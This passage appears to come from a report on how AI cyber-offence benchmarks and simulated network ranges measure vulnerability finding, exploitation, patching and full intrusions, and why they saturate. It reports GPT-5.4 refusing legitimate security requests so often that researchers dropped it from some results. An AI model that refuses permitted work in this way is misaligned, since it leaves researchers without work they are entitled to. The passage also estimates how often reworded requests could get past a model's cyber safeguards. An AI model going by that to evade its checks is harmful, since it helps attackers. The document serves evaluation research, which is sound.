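A list can also cause the opposite mistake, where a benchmark accepts an input that crashes the program through the wrong flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) checks for this mistake among the answers CyberGym accepted from one model. It also audits the materials for all the tasks, but doesn't test how much correcting those materials would change the scores.

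A test can avoid relying on a list of known flaws by accepting any crash and grading its severity, as Anthropic's private test on OSS-Fuzz programs does. Real flaws then don't lose credit for being unlisted, but a high score may include many minor crashes, several of which may come from the same flaw.

Another way is to search current software and have people check every reported flaw. Wang and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the latest code of 431 projects without telling them about any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to 7 confirmed zero-days. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22 confirmed zero-days, including 4 that GPT-4.1 had also found. Together, the models found 25 different zero-days.

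The overlap formula from the section on flaw depletion gives a rough idea of what they missed:

N = 7 × 22 / 4 ≈ 39

By this estimate, about 14 similar flaws remained. The true number is probably higher, because the two models used the same scaffold and may have missed the same flaws. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, since maintainers can fix the flaws once they know about them and new code may add others.

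Wang and colleagues also say that CyberGym scores correlate strongly with real-world discovery. Their run on current code gives some evidence of a link, but it compares only two models, so it can show that the one with the higher score found more vulnerabilities but not how strong the correlation is.

### When more finds make a system less useful

A false positive is a report of a flaw that isn't there. Recall takes no account of such reports, so evaluators also calculate a second rate:

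false positive rate = safe items wrongly flagged / all safe items

A system that calls everything vulnerable has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate. Even a low false positive rate can mean thousands of wrong reports, as on PrimeVul.

In the test by Dahiya and colleagues, every general-purpose model wrongly flagged at least 15% of the safe functions, while their own specialised defence model wrongly flagged 9.7%. The table shows what would happen if three of these models kept the same rates on 10,000 functions with 100 flaws and a security team had time to check 500 reports chosen at random.

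| Model | Vulnerable functions found in the test | Safe functions flagged in the test | Flaws found in 10,000 functions | False alarms in 10,000 functions | Real flaws in 500 checked reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 of 78 | 31 of 72 | 92 | 4,260 | 11 |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 of 78 | 11 of 72 | 82 | 1,510 | 26 |
| Specialised defence model | 66 of 78 | 7 of 72 | 85 | 960 | 40 |

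The team using Sonnet 4.6 confirms the fewest flaws, even though the model finds the most. It raises about 46 false alarms for each real flaw, compared with 18 for Codex 5.3 and 11 for the defence model. depthfirst recommends reporting the number of false alarms per confirmed flaw. This figure has to come from code with a realistic share of safe functions, since Sonnet 4.6 raised fewer than one false alarm for every two real flaws in the original test.

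These rates apply to models that read a single function and give a verdict. An agent that can run the program can reject many of its own mistakes, so false positives are a bigger problem for flaws that don't cause a crash. Using a structured testing procedure, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 48 of the 118 flaws in Dahiya and colleagues' five web applications and reported 45 that didn't exist.

A report can also be technically correct but useless. Dahiya and colleagues separate false positives from duplicates, intended behaviour, and flaws with no practical effect. A maintainer has to read all these reports, but a test that checks only whether each one describes something real would count many of them as successes.

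### Partial credit for exploits

An exploit for a modern browser takes several steps, and a model can complete most of them and still fail. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore gives credit for 16 achievements on each of 41 flaws in V8. The achievements form five levels: reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, controlling memory outside it, and taking over the program.

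The agent gets the vulnerable version, a short description and the patch, so the test doesn't measure discovery. It has three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns in each. A turn is one round of thinking and one action. Programs check every achievement. For example, to test whether an agent can read memory outside the sandbox, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the agent's code returns it. The grader repeats its checks with new random values, so an agent can't pass by copying an old answer. In the main runs, this stopped 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses.

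The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each level without reminders during the run.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
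| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 would both score zero on a test that counted only the last column, and most of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5 would not show up if the test counted only crashes.

A calculation shows why such ties are common on long tasks. Suppose an exploit has five steps that must be completed in order, and model A completes each step it attempts 30% of the time while model B does so 40% of the time. A's chance of completing the exploit is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, and B's is 0.4^5, or about 1%. On 41 flaws, there is a 59% chance that neither model completes a single exploit. But on average A would complete 17 or 18 steps and B about 27, so counting steps would usually show that B is better.

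Average scores out of 16 are consistent with the table. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports 9.90 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5 in runs with reminders, and 9.55 and 4.30 without. The article describes the reminders as human hints, but according to Lee and Brumley's website, software sends them automatically when a model stalls or tries to stop early.

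With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13 without them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection errors. A comparison that used reminders for every model would therefore have measured both skill at exploitation and how well each model copes with interruptions.

The 16 points aren't equally hard to earn. Two require only reaching the faulty code, which is easy because the patch shows where it is. Five are for control outside the sandbox. A rise from 2 to 4 may reflect a smaller improvement than a rise from 10 to 12. The cheapest runs that triggered a flaw cost $0.32, compared with $5 for control inside the sandbox and $14 for control outside it.

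The ladder also gives no extra credit for an unusually good exploit. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built an exploit that works almost every time, while the publicly known ones depend partly on luck. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) quotes Lee, who had discussed the same plan with another expert and rejected it as too complex.

OpenAI reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, so the benchmark probably has much less room to show further improvement. However, the rate at which models run their own code on OpenAI's internal version can still rise.

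### A broader test of exploitation

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software but scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. A second model judges whether the agent used that flaw to retrieve a secret.

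In May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120, with two hours for each and the standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview did better on two of the three groups of software, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview on only 12. Success rates fell substantially, but not to zero, when the researchers switched the defences on.

The intended-flaw rule matters here too. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it either retrieved it another way or failed the judge's check for some other reason. A defender would still want to know about those attacks, but they don't show that the model could exploit the flaw it was given. Lee and Brumley also object that a model acting as judge may give inconsistent verdicts, so ExploitBench uses only programs to judge results.

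Effort also affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 7 flaws, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, succeeded on 15. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, whereas Opus 4.6 worked for 67 minutes and Mythos Preview for 102. A low score may therefore mean that a model stopped early rather than that it lacks the skill.

The practical ceiling is 60–70%, and the highest score so far, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5%, is already roughly 70–80% of that. The test can still measure improvement, but much less than if 100% were achievable.

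Neither benchmark tests a complete attack. The agent already knows the flaw and can practise on the same version of the program that the test uses. A real attacker may not know which version a victim runs, and may also have to avoid security software and keep access after breaking in. High scores therefore show that a model can build exploits under controlled conditions, but not how often it would succeed against a real organisation.

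### Whether a repair really works

A patch can stop a crash by deleting the faulty feature, but this breaks the program. CyberGym-E2E guards against such patches by running the project developers' own tests. Human experts checked that those tests cover the code around the flaw. Shi and colleagues judge a patch by what it does rather than how closely its text matches the original fix, because many good patches change a different part of the code.

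Existing tests may still be too weak, because tests written before the fix mainly show that the old features still work. Among patches that stopped the crash, about 12% of Opus 4.5's failed the project's tests, compared with under 1% of GPT-5.4's. Newer models may break less, but patches in the Northwestern study often failed tests written specifically for the real fix.

Shi and colleagues also found a few shallow patches, which add a check where the program crashes but leave the underlying mistake, which could cause a crash somewhere else. They recommend that a person or another model review these patches, which count as successes because they pass all the grading checks.

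CyberBench instead runs the patched program on hidden inputs and compares its behaviour with that of the maintainers' fixed version. In one task, a library that reads XML files used a piece of memory after releasing it. A DeepSeek model changed the code near the crash and failed. GPT-5.5 changed how the library manages that memory, in another file, and passed. Hidden inputs can still miss part of a problem. In a task on smart-card software, small patches from three models passed, although the maintainers had chosen a broader fix.

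Vals AI also had to fix the benchmark. For the current version, it reran the models without internet access, strengthened the grader, and published only the 56 repair tasks it could grade reliably. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so progress can't be measured across the two versions.

### What a score in dollars measures

Counting flaws gives a minor bug the same weight as a disastrous one. BountyBench weights flaws by their value in money. It uses 40 flaws in 25 systems for which companies offered bounties, or rewards for reporting them, and has separate tasks for finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw. Pricing each flaw lets researchers add up results across very different programs and compare them with the cost of running the agent.

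But companies choose what bounties to pay, and the amounts may have little to do with difficulty. Google offers the same $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw in ExploitBench, even though Mythos Preview fully exploited some of them and made little progress on others. Scoring by bounty would give Mythos Preview $180,000 for its 18 complete exploits and every other model in the main runs nothing, which would bring back the ties that the ladder was designed to break.

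SCONE-bench measures theft more directly. In a simulation, the agent tries to steal funds from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The score is the amount stolen, converted to dollars at the exchange rate on the day the contract was actually attacked. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 attacks from 2026, all more recent than the tested models' training data, and gave each model eight attempts per contract.

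Mythos Preview stole $35 million in the simulation, about $15 million more than the next model. The dollar total partly measures skill that a count of exploited flaws would miss, because two models can exploit the same flaw and one can take more money. But Mythos Preview led largely because it was the only model to break all 12 contracts. A few large contracts can also decide the score. A model that breaks one contract holding $20 million scores 20 times as high as a model that breaks ten contracts holding $100,000 each.

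The same problem makes dollar scores unreliable for measuring how fast models are improving. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount stolen doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, and say that the trend hasn't yet levelled off. If it continued for a year, $35 million would become about $5 trillion. The 12 contracts hold a fixed amount of money, and Mythos Preview has already broken all of them, so a better model can improve its score only by taking more from the same contracts.

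Dollar scores work best for judging whether an attack or a defence would pay. If a model steals $50,000 in a simulation that costs $100 to run, criminals have a clear motive to use it. Dollar scores work less well for flaws whose harm has no obvious price, such as those that expose medical records. They also work less well for comparing models, because the amount stolen is a poor measure of how hard it was to steal.

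## Tests on simulated networks

An attack on a company usually involves more than one software flaw. An attacker might break into a web server, find an employee's password in a file there, use it to log in to a second machine, and reach the customer database from that machine. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack like this without help.

### What a range adds to a single task

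AISI started with puzzles from hacking competitions and later built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the puzzles were unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* similarly argues that a task such as getting a program to run the attacker's code isolates one skill, while a real operation chains many such tasks together.

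A long chain of attack steps takes planning, since the agent has to remember what it found on one machine and recognise hours later that the finding gives access to another. It also has to notice when a step has failed and try something else. Several weaknesses may be useful only in combination. AISI describes a real misconfiguration that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data, but only through five steps. A frontier model found the route for under £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

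The Last Ones, the range on which AISI has published the most results, simulates a corporate network with a protected internal database. To steal data from the database, the agent has to complete 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine, and reverse engineering. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the agent works with standard hacking tools and a simple scaffold. Because a run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can hold in memory at once, the scaffold condenses earlier parts of the run as the agent works.

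### Counting steps and counting complete attacks

Evaluators can score a range by how many steps the agent completes or by how often it finishes the whole attack. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability q, and the first failure ends the run. Then

average steps completed = q + q² + … + q³²

chance of completing the attack = q³²

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Chance of completing the attack |
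|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

As on ExploitBench, counting completed steps helps distinguish between weak models, which almost never finish an attack. Counting complete attacks is better for comparing strong models, because raising the success rate on each step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the chance of finishing.

The table also shows how valuable recovery is. If an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps notices every failure and can retry each step once, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing rises from 3% to 72%. This assumes that the second try is independent of the first, but real models often repeat their mistakes. It also assumes that mistakes do no lasting harm. In a real network, a failed step can lock an account or alert someone.

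Very different results can have the same average. If five runs finish all 32 steps and five fail at the first, the average is 16 steps, the same as if all ten had stopped halfway. AISI's chart for The Last Ones shows the best and worst run at each token budget as well as the average. The steps are also grouped into nine milestones, which McFadyen and colleagues use to score progress, so an agent that stops one step short of a milestone gets no credit for its progress since the previous one.

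### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that the model could exploit systems with weak security. Tests on this range could show little more than that.

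A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that its estimate of the best AI's abilities can change noticeably with a later version of an existing model.

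The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence for this, because two versions that each had a 45% chance of success per attempt would differ by at least three successes in ten attempts about a quarter of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence, because a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time.

These results don't give a rate of progress. AISI left the ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two of them. Both were small networks without active defenders, and the attacker already had access at the start. AISI also built a weak path through each one, so an agent could correctly assume that a way through existed, whereas a real network may not have one.

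### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next major range, Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many recommended security practices, and AISI didn't deliberately build in a route for attackers.

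Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three separately administered parts, for the main business, network management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated machine for sensitive work, and security software monitors individual computers. The agent starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without login details. Its goal is to take control of the research part's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

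| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Mathur, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. The "five hours" in several headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median run took almost three times as long.

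A model that succeeds in 78% of runs would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, so the true rate could be somewhat under 80%. Even at that rate, the model would be far more reliable than any model had been on The Last Ones in May.

AISI was particularly struck by how the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, built new tools, and repaired broken ones. Some of this work required knowledge of network protocols, cryptography, and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI switched off internet access, so the models couldn't look up the answers.

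AISI takes this behaviour as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving, because it says none of its earlier ranges had produced it. But the earlier ranges contained planted routes, so models had less need to do research. An older model might have behaved the same way if it had faced the same obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are more convincing evidence of a change, because it faced those obstacles and never got past all of them.

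The result also bears on "Critical", OpenAI's highest risk level for cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy closely matches the second description, except that a mistake in the set-up removed part of the start of the attack.

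### How much the caveats matter

AISI lists many limitations. Most of them presumably applied to all three models, so they do little to weaken the conclusion that the Astra models are better attackers than GPT-5.6 Sol. The limitations weaken, to varying degrees, the conclusion that the Astra models could break into a well-protected company.

The mistake in the set-up was a misconfigured router that let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines that face outwards. The models still had no login details. Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, but AISI's earlier ranges also started the attacker inside. AISI did not plant the route through the router, and real administrators misconfigure routers too. But these runs don't show whether the models would have got through without it.

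AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Both conclusions about ability still hold, because refusals would only have hidden what the models can do, but safeguards affect who can use that ability. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every rewording of a request were an independent try, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from GPT-6 Astra. But a single answer is far less useful than 15 hours of help, and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers higher-risk. These protections apply only to models that the developer runs itself, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027.

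The simulated machines lacked some technical protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows features, including one that isolates stored login secrets, because they worked badly on these machines. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move through a network, so turning off that feature may have made the attack easier. The machines also lacked any patches issued since September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company with up-to-date patches and all of these features would have been a harder target, but many companies have neither.

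Zero Energy was also small, and it managed logins without cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today. It had no real users who might click on a malicious link and no forgotten old machines for an attacker to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

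The most serious limitation is that no person or AI system investigated suspicious activity, isolated a machine or changed a password, although the protective software worked automatically. Haigh warns that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. They also don't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Other choices probably made the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. According to Engadget, AISI presents the results as a minimum. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

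### Why none to all doesn't show the size of the gain

A small improvement could explain the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and GPT-6 Astra's perfect record. If every route through a network required the attacker to understand one unfamiliar protocol, a model that couldn't quite understand it would fail every time. A slightly better model might succeed every time, given enough tokens to keep trying.

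Tests with many targets of different difficulty are more informative here. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. When Irregular introduced its scenario tests, no model it had tried could solve any of them. The table compares Irregular's later results for the same two models with AISI's. FrontierCyber, also from Irregular, uses real software and hardware instead of a simulated network.

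| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% |

The newer model gained between 0 and 100 points, depending on the test. The difficulty labels aren't entirely reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

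CyScenarioBench probably gives the best estimate of the gain on long attacks, because neither model scores near the top or bottom. The chance of success rose from 27% to 59%, so the odds rose almost fourfold (from about 0.37:1 to 1.44:1). A rise of that size would be unlikely to produce the Zero Energy result, so the two tests differ greatly. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 25% chance on Zero Energy and was merely unlucky, a fourfold rise in the odds would give the newer model a 57% chance, and it would complete all eleven runs only about once in 500 tries.

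The difference seems more likely to come mostly from a sharp threshold on the Zero Energy range than from a larger improvement there. Every run of Zero Energy attempts the same problem, while CyScenarioBench averages over several scenarios, and a better model typically improves on some of them before others. Irregular may also have used different tools and budgets from AISI, so the comparison is rough.

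AISI could narrow the gap by reporting how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed. Reaching the last obstacle would suggest a much smaller difference than getting stuck at the first. Earlier ranges had planned routes, which made this easy to measure. A range without one has no fixed list of steps, so AISI would have to count other achievements, such as gaining control of each part of the network. AISI has also built a series of harder ranges since April, and any that fall between The Last Ones and Zero Energy in difficulty could help.

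Both Astra models got perfect scores, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was 2.8 times as fast as the other model's, although the speed of OpenAI's servers may explain some of that. Price cuts also affect the cost comparison. Token counts would be a cleaner measure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

### Adding defenders

In a defended network, an attacker has to finish before somebody stops it, so speed affects the success rate. Suppose the defenders have the same chance d of noticing and stopping the attack in each hour. An attack that lasts T hours then goes undetected with probability

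(1 − d)^T

| Run on Zero Energy | Length | Undetected if d is 2% | Undetected if d is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 90% | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 73% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 42% | 1% |

Against a good security team, the two models would no longer tie. The calculation is simplistic, because real attacks are easier to detect at some moments than at others, and a model that knew about the defenders might work more slowly and carefully. It also leaves out skill at avoiding detection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was about as good at this as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If that skill is improving slowly, progress against defended networks could be much slower than the Zero Energy results suggest.

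AISI has worked towards defended ranges since at least February 2025, when Ghanem's talk mentioned defensive tools as part of its range design. In May 2026, AISI said it was adding active defences to make its tests more realistic. Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to respond to an attack. For the next version, AISI plans stronger isolation within the network and two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing the two would show how much the accidental head start helped.

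Human defenders would be realistic but expensive. At the median times, watching GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would take about 185 hours, and watching GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would take about 470. A team would also probably learn from the first few attacks and stop later ones sooner, so the runs wouldn't be comparable.

AI defenders are cheaper than human defenders and can start every run without any memory of the last. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes ranges in which an attacking AI and a defending AI operate at the same time. It argues that static tests can't show how an attacker would behave against an automated defender that reacts at machine speed. The company promotes its own defensive AI, so it has an interest in this argument, but AISI's results also don't show how an attacker would behave against such a defender.

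An AI defender makes scores harder to interpret because they depend on the skill of both attacker and defender. If attacks succeed in 60% of runs one year and 30% the next, the attackers may have become worse or the defenders better. To measure whether attackers have improved, evaluators would have to run old and new attackers against the same version of the defender. They could then upgrade the defender and run the same attackers again to see how much of the newer attackers' advantage remains.

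## How to design a test that keeps measuring progress

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Models will eventually solve any test if they keep improving, but designers can make a test useful for longer and make sure they can still track the trend after replacing it.

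### Choosing the difficulty

How long a test lasts depends on the scores at launch and on how fast models improve. A convenient way to measure improvement is by the growth in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The best Cybench score rose from 17.5% to 82% in about 15 months, so the odds quadrupled roughly every seven months. On CyberGym they quadrupled every four or five months. If the odds on a new test quadruple every six months, how long it lasts depends on the starting score as follows.

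| Best score at launch | Months until the best score reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 22 |
| 0.1% | 39 |

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and consider a test dead if the best model scores 80% at launch. They draw on advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming test SWE-bench and suggests aiming for "-200%", which means problems so hard that models could become three times as good and still score zero.

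One reason to make the test that hard is that models improve while it is being built. If construction takes five months and the odds of success quadruple every six months, those odds roughly triple before the test is ready, so a test designed for a 5% score would start at about 14%.

A score of zero is weak evidence of how capable a model is. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem still has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 problems in a test. A model with a 0.1% chance, thirty times lower, would probably score zero too. If every model fails, the problems themselves may be broken. Irregular's scenario tests, which no model could solve at first, became a useful measure of progress only once some models began to succeed.

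Test designers don't have to guess the right level of difficulty if they include a wide range. If a test has problems that take experts ten minutes, an hour, a day and a month, some of them will be near the limit of any model for years. But the test will be less precise, because problems that are far too easy or far too hard for a model add little information about its ability. With 200 problems that a model solves half the time, the margin of error is 7 points. If only 40 of the 200 are at that level, the margin on those is 15 points. Zero Energy had no spread of difficulty, which helps explain why scores on it jumped from 0% to 100%.

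### Measuring more than pass or fail

The security company CrowdStrike argues in *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) that finding flaws is a popular test because the result is binary. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, such a test only shows whether a model has passed a threshold. CrowdStrike sells defensive work and wants more tests of it, but this criticism applies to any pass-or-fail score. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that the next tests should measure how much effort or money an attack takes.

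Evaluators can compare models by the number of tokens they use, which can separate even models with perfect records, such as the two Astra models, and isn't affected by price changes. But if they count only successful runs, a model that solves only the easiest problems will look efficient. They can avoid this by reporting the token budget at which a model finds half of all the flaws in the test. A successor might cut that budget from 40 million tokens to 10 million, and later models could lower it further.

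A ladder of steps like ExploitBench's has a top rung. Severity has no such obvious limit, but people often have to judge it.

A small, fixed token budget keeps scores comparable and delays saturation, but like AISI's timed tasks, it understates what models can do. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving each model a large budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it reported each flaw. One run then also gives a score for every smaller budget. The scores for smaller budgets are approximate, because a model may use tokens less efficiently when it has plenty.

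### Human experts and clean code

Human experts can show that a hard problem is solvable, and the time they take measures its difficulty independently of which models took the test. But Akhtar and colleagues left human performance out of their definition of saturation. Comprehensive human results are often impossible to get, and researchers measure them inconsistently. A test can also still distinguish between models after they have passed the human level.

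A human baseline also needs context. Dahiya and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents found 9 vulnerabilities and human testers found 49, but that comparison means little without knowing how many people took part and how long they worked. Good baselines are also expensive. If three experts each spend five hours on each of 100 flaws, at $150 an hour, the work costs $225,000.

Including clean code, which has no known flaw, in a test shows which models raise too many false alarms. On C functions from Dahiya and colleagues, four of six general-purpose models caught at least 95% of the flaws, but at most 58% of their warnings were correct. Those four would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only flawed functions.

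Nobody can be sure a large program is clean. Even a function that has been patched may contain another flaw. An expert therefore has to check any apparent false alarm before it counts against the model, which makes clean code one of the more labor-intensive parts of a test.

### Private and replaced problems

Keeping test problems private reduces contamination. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on data that nobody else has. Private problems can still leak, because a developer could keep a copy of any problem an evaluator sends to a model on the developer's servers.

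Outsiders can't check a private test for wrong answers or a faulty grader. Evaluators can partly solve this by retiring some problems each year and publishing them with every model's attempts. An independent auditor could inspect the rest.

Replacing the problems regularly protects against memorisation even if the old ones leak. But the new batch will be a little easier or harder than the last, so a change in scores may come from the problems rather than the models.

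### Linking an old test to a new one

Designers can keep tracking the same trend by including some of the old problems in the new test. Evaluators can then compare models' scores on the old and new problems to measure how much harder the new ones are, and use that difference to put later scores on the old scale.

Suppose models A and B take both an old test and its replacement, which combines 100 of the old problems with 100 new ones. Model C comes out later and takes only the new problems.

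| Model | Score on shared old problems | Odds | Score on new problems | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 20% | 0.25 |
| B | 90% | 9 | 36% | 0.56 |
| C | Not tested | – | 69% | 2.2 |

A's and B's odds are both 16 times lower on the new problems than on the old ones (4 / 0.25 and 9 / 0.5625). So C's odds on the old problems should be about 16 × 2.2, or 36, which corresponds to a score of 97%.

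On the old test, models A, B and C would have scored 80%, 90% and 97%. The odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) rose by a factor of 2.25 from A to B and by a factor of about 4 from B to C. By this measure progress sped up, even though the gain in percentage points fell from 10 to 7.

The calculation is exact only if the problems within each set are about equally hard. If their difficulty varies widely, evaluators would estimate it separately for each problem using item response theory, as Epoch AI does for whole benchmarks. The calculation also requires many shared problems. With 100 in each set, chance alone could shift model A's factor of 16 to anywhere between about 8 and 32.

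Memorisation can also distort the link. If B had seen some of the old answers and scored 95% on the shared problems instead of 90%, the new problems would seem 34 times harder for B but only 16 times harder for A. Evaluators would see from this disagreement that something was wrong. The same disagreement could also arise because the new problems test a different skill, in which case no single scale fits both sets.

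### Grading findings later

Delayed scoring uses problems whose answers nobody knows yet. Evaluators freeze a copy of current software, let a model search it, and store the reports. They publish a digital fingerprint of the reports, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them. After a fixed time, perhaps a year, they compare the reports with the flaws discovered since then in the frozen version.

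The model can't have memorised the answers. Unlike HoF-Bench's list, the eventual list can also include flaws that were too hard for any system that existed on the day of the test.

Serious flaws can't stay secret for a year just to keep the experiment tidy, so evaluators have to report them to the maintainers at once. Once the maintainers fix them, other people won't find them in newer versions. A list made only of other people's discoveries would then consist mostly of flaws the model had missed, and its score would be close to zero. The score therefore has to include the model's own confirmed finds:

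score = confirmed finds / (confirmed finds + flaws only others found)

If maintainers confirm 30 of the model's finds, and other people find 10 more flaws within six months, the score is 30 / 40, or 75%. If the others have found a total of 20 after a year, the score falls to 60%. The waiting time must therefore be the same for every model. A year of unusually heavy searching would still lower the score, as would have happened in 2026. The fairest comparison is to have an old and a new model search the same frozen code, and to grade both against one combined list of flaws.

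The score leaves out flaws that nobody finds within the year, so it is probably too high. Maintainers with a backlog may not have checked all the model's reports by the end of the year either.

Delayed scoring requires someone to collect the later discoveries. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. If the clearinghouse works as described, it would have much of the necessary information.

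### Who can run these tests

Outside researchers mostly use the public versions of models, which have safeguards that make them refuse some security work. In Dahiya and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 refused legitimate requests in two or three out of every five runs. It stopped so often during their structured procedure that they left it out of those results. If a model refuses half of all tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 30%, and a later version with looser safeguards could score higher even if it were no more capable.

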